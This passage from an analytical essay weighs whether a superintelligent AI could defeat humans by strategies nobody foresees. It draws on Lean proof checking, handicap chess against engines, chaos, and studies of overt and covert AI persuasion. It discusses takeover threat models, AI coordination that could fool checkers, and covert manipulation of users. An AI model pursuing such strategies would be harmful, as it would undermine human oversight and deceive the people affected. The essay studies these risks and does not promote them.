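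Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean organisation, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. So Claude helped produce both the Riemann proof and one of the checkers that accepted it, which is uncomfortably close to the coordination between AIs that worries Bob. Outsiders contributed independent checkers, which makes this less of a concern. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) also says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone asked it to.

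### Four tests for a checked proof

Even a perfect checker would not be enough to justify believing a theorem. Buzzard's post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, set out four questions to ask before believing a theorem because Lean accepted it. The Lean community used them for the Riemann proof eight days later.

| Question | What could go wrong | How the Riemann proof passed |
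|---|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the intended theorem? | A small slip can change its meaning. | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. |
| Does the code compile? | It may contain errors or be too large for most computers. | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof. |
| Does the code prove that statement? | It may prove something weaker. | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement. |
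| Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in Lean? | The kernel may accept an invalid step. | Several checkers accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron. |

The first question is the hardest to automate. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, which counts 0 as a natural number, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The checker would correctly reject any proof of the statement and accept a proof that it is false. Anyone who misread the statement would then think that Fermat's Last Theorem had been disproved.

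The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because Mathlib already contained its statement. A formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a large theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the groups that are hardest to describe. In October 2026, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

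### Is the oracle still useless?

The Riemann proof supports Alice's claim that such a system could advance mathematics a great deal. But her oracle would have told mathematicians only that the hypothesis was provable, which is less than they now have. The Lean and Mathlib communities are looking forward to work that explains the proof's new ideas, which nobody could extract from the oracle's single bit. Bob's complaint was also about protection from dangerous AI, which the truth of the Riemann hypothesis does not provide.

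Con-leche is a better answer to Bob. "This program never accepts a proof of a false statement" is a theorem that people can choose in advance, and knowing that it is true makes real software safer. A one-bit oracle could be valuable for theorems of this kind. The oracle would not make the program safe to accept from an untrusted AI, because a program is a rich output and the theorem doesn't cover behaviour left out of its statement. Someone would still have to state exactly which property makes a system safe, and Bob had already said that thinking up the theorems was most of the work.

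## The argument that a superintelligence would surprise us, and the objections

In the dialogue about the provability oracle, Alice blocks each escape route that Bob describes, but she can't block one that neither of them has thought of. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence acting in the world to find routes of that kind. The argument has four steps:

1. The real world is a rich domain, so people cannot list all the good strategies in it.
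2. An agent that is better than people at finding strategies will consider some that they have not.
3. People also don't know all the facts that determine what works. Some of the agent's best strategies may depend on facts they lack, and they would not recognise such a strategy as a good one even if someone showed it to them.
4. So if people look for a way such an agent could defeat them and find none, this is only weak evidence that there is none.

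How weak depends on how good the search was. Suppose you start out thinking that a winning strategy is as likely as not to exist, and that you would have a 90% chance of finding it if it did. If you then find nothing, the probability that one exists falls from 50% to

0.5 × 0.1 ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%.

If you had a 20% chance of finding it, the probability falls only to 44%. In logical tic-tac-toe, where you can check everything, it falls to zero.

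Even the poorer search's failure to find a winning strategy is weak evidence that none exists, so someone who thought there was a 1% chance of one existing should now put it at about 0.8%. Critics can therefore answer the argument by giving reasons to think that no winning strategy exists, or that people would have found it.

### An air conditioner in the 10th century

Arbital calls the situation in the third step strong cognitive uncontainability. Its example is a person from the 10th century guessing how people in the 20th century cool their houses. They would understand the problem and might suggest building somewhere cooler or running a stream through the living room, but they would not think of an air conditioner. Even an exact blueprint would not convince them, because they don't know how a gas's temperature changes with its pressure, or that electricity can drive a compressor.

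Nothing like this can happen in logical chess, because every fact about the game follows from rules that the loser already knows.

Arbital gives two kinds of argument for expecting strong uncontainability in the real world. The first is that some domains are still partly unknown, such as human psychology, which is complicated and which people have often found surprising ways to exploit. The second is that people in the 10th century could not have anticipated the 20th, although they had the same kind of brain, and that it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know all the laws of nature.

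The historical argument is good evidence that unknown facts can matter enormously, but weaker evidence about intelligence. In their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman point out that Newton achieved more than Archimedes because he lived later and had more to build on, not because he was cleverer. The air conditioner likewise came from centuries of experiments, and a superintelligence would also need some way to learn the facts it used.

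On the other side, Arbital points to domains that people understand well. Chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei, so we can be confident that no agent, however intelligent, will turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Arbital also mentions the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of aliens in such a large universe. Their absence would be even harder to explain if faster-than-light travel were possible, so it is weak evidence that such travel is impossible. Both arguments rule out particular feats, but not other routes to the same goal, such as buying gold instead of making it.

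### Playing without a queen

A chess player can have better ideas than the opponent and still lose because they have too few pieces. An amateur rated roughly 1,100 tested this by playing Stockfish 14, rated about 3,550, with some of the engine's pieces removed. In an even game, the amateur would have about a 1 in 1.3 million chance of winning under the standard rating formula.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | Amateur's results |
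|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Won once in about 50 games |
| Knight | Lost every game of a few |

The amateur tried to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth nine points, the amateur started with 39 points against Stockfish's 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, increasing the lead from 30% to 50% and leaving Stockfish fewer pieces to attack with. The extra rook helped far less than the two extra bishops, although it is worth only one point less. A rook starts in a corner and usually matters late in the game, by which time Stockfish had often won the material back.

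An advantage is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. One grandmaster estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old. The *‘AI chess’ directory* lists a 2020 match in which Smerdon, a grandmaster, beat the engine Komodo 5–1 with the same knight advantage the amateur had in defeat.

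Stockfish plays as if its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor assumption when it is a queen down and needs the opponent to make mistakes. Developers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela, for handicap games. According to Lichess, which hosts these bots, Leela avoids exchanges even when that objectively worsens its position, and chooses unusual pawn structures that humans have little experience with. The amateur's main method against Stockfish, exchanging pieces, would therefore be harder to use against Leela.

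Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, collected games by the version that plays without two or more pieces. He finds that it usually overcomes its handicap against him. In the comments, a player with a Lichess blitz rating of about 2,470 reports needing about 70 games to score above 50% against the version without a queen. Someone who had played only about 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela after about nine attempts when it had no bishops or knights.

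The sample is large, since LeelaPieceOdds had played about 105,000 games by the time of Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. But Gillen thinks the results overstate the engine's strength, because people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder setting, and many copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes. Even so, the handicap needed to beat an engine clearly depends on whether the engine has learned what mistakes its opponents tend to make.

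The usual reply to the experiment is that Stockfish had no way to get its queen back, whereas a player in the real world could earn money, recruit allies, steal, or invent something. The amateur accepts that secrecy, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. But humanity's material advantage could be much greater than a queen, especially if people discovered a hostile AI while it still depended on them for electricity and computers.

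This reply shows that the results don't carry over directly to the world, but it doesn't show that a material advantage stops mattering there. Nobody knows what real-world advantage would be equivalent to a queen in chess. Much would depend on whether the AI could gain resources before anyone tried to stop it, which is a matter of timing as well as intelligence.

### Is chess a special case?

Greater intelligence may bring a larger advantage in chess than in some real-world domains. Barak and Edelman expect AI to surpass people in fields such as engineering and hacking, where someone can judge a piece of work on its own merits. They expect a much smaller advantage in running companies or countries, where it may take years to see whether a strategy works and the outcome depends on many unpredictable people. In such work, elaborate plans of move and counter-move, which they call "three-dimensional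 chess", would bring diminishing returns.

Barak and Edelman draw some of their evidence from Swedish army tests. Men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.85 for chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees and 0.6 for mayors. Barak and Edelman argue that if the ability these tests measure were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%. But in the same data, chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. And a comparison among humans can't show what happens far above the human range.

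Their point about tools is stronger. Humans facing a hostile AI would have other AI systems to help them find weaknesses and secure their software. In the earlier calculation, this help would increase the chance that a search finds a dangerous strategy if there is one. A reader of the essay objects that an AI would need only one successful strategy, so it is not enough for most elaborate plans to fail.

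Yudkowsky (2025) satirises a cruder view in *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, that ability has a ceiling and humans have already reached it. Mr. Humman, a small-town club player, gives himself a 40% chance against a visiting international master, Mr. Assi, and loses while Assi is also playing two other people. Humman admits that Assi is faster but can't see how Assi's moves could be better, since he noticed no unfamiliar ideas in them.

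Humman later says the same about superintelligence, arguing that nothing can be truly more intelligent than a species with language and abstract thought. A woman named Tessa answers that such arguments would also prove that humans are no smarter than squirrels. She adds that a human brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on 20 watts. While Humman is explaining how much he could offer the machines, two flying robots the size of mosquitoes kill both him and Tessa.

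The story shows convincingly how a weak player can fail to notice how far behind he is. It doesn't answer Barak and Edelman, who already accept that AI will outperform people in many fields. Assi even helps their case by conceding that, although one player can be simply better than another in "the smaller universe of chess", Humman surely knows many things that Assi does not. The dispute is over whether that kind of general advantage is possible in the wider world. Tessa's examples make it plausible but don't show how large it would be.

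### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Some things are unpredictable for any mind. AI Impacts, a research group, uses the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom grows as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more precisely than the size of an atom, so nobody can predict its path beyond those 12 bounces.

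Long before that limit, more precise measurement extends predictions only a little. Someone who knew the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces, and measuring it a million times more precisely would add only about nine more. If politics and markets behave like this, a superintelligence could know far more than we do and still not predict much further ahead.

But an agent that can keep correcting its course doesn't need to predict as far ahead. A pinball player with flippers only has to react when the ball comes near. An air conditioner keeps a house cool without a weather forecast because it responds to the temperature in the room. So although chaos is a good reason to doubt a plan that depends on how particular people will react three years from now, it gives little reason to doubt that an agent could find a new mechanism that works reliably, as the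 air conditioner did when it was new.

### Better versions of familiar ideas

*What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* uses AlphaZero to argue that a superintelligence might mostly do what people do, only better. AlphaZero is an artificial narrow intelligence (ANI), meaning an AI for one kind of task. On its own, it rediscovered chess openings that people had played for centuries. Researchers found many human concepts in its neural network, such as the balance of material. Its main lessons for human players were to advance the pawn on the edge of the board more often and to worry less about sacrificing pawns to restrict the opponent.

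The essay predicts the same of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could handle any kind of task. Asked for a fusion power plant, an AGI would start from known ways of confining plasma and improve them through simulation and experiment. If that is right, people could foresee the general form of its strategies, and a failed search would be better evidence than the argument for surprise allows.

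A reader replies that Go turned out differently. The best programs now play openings that people considered bad in 2015, such as an early invasion of the corner at the "3-3 point", and human players have adopted them. Experts could see this move but had misjudged it. This was a strategic surprise, but it differs from the air conditioner example because the experts knew all the rules and could learn the move's value by playing it.

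Yudkowsky replies in the comments that chess is too simple to be a fair test. He says a superintelligence could not beat a short computer program at logical tic-tac-toe, while 21st-century Russia could easily conquer the 11th-century world. He places chess between the two, but closer to tic-tac-toe. Another reader objects that Russia would bring its tanks and whole economy, and that two hundred people with modern knowledge but no equipment might not get very far.

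That objection is fair, because the example combines knowledge with material strength, and the handicap games show that material strength alone can be decisive. The comparison between chess and Go is better evidence. It suggests that the richer game left more for machines to discover, although two board games are not much to extrapolate from. The second step of the argument is also only that an agent would *consider* unfamiliar strategies. It might still choose a familiar one if that worked well enough.

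### What the persuasion studies measure

Human psychology is Arbital's own example of a partly unknown domain. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence would help much there, writing that anyone who has tried to get a toy away from a child knows how little it counts for. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in nearly 19,000 conversations. In most cases, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation.

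AI moved opinion by about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did. Professional canvassers managed 6.9 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, managed 8.3, although they had chosen the issues and prepared for them. The debaters reached 9.7 after coaching with the AI that had beaten them. Hackenburg and colleagues then made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them.

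| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human speed and length | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Less than 1 | – |

When limited to human speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. It made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. The AI's superhuman strength came from a familiar method. The debaters also knew how to support a position with facts, but they couldn't type them fast enough.

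*Just the Facts* (2026) supports this explanation. In conversations about conspiracy theories, an AI that supplied facts and counterarguments without trying to persuade reduced belief by about 12 points, roughly as much as an AI that did try to persuade. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument did much worse.

AI was also better at raising money. It increased donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity increased them by about 7 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

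In a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, covert persuasion changed opinions far less than open persuasion. They assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

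This experiment measures the everyday effect of a strategy that people had already foreseen and feared. The effect may be small partly because the subject seldom came up, but anyone who tried the strategy in practice would face the same limit. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence of superhuman persuasion outside studies, although any political campaign could use the technology.

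Neither experiment was designed to find a strategy that nobody had foreseen. In the policy conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI to persuade by providing information, because earlier research had found that this worked best, and Velez and colleagues chose the covert method themselves. To look for a new strategy, researchers would have to ask experts to list every method they thought might work, then let the AI choose its own. If the AI succeeded with something that was not on the list, they could describe it to other experts and ask whether they would have expected it to work. If those experts said no, that would be evidence of a small-scale version of the air conditioner example, a strategy that people would not expect to work even after hearing it described.
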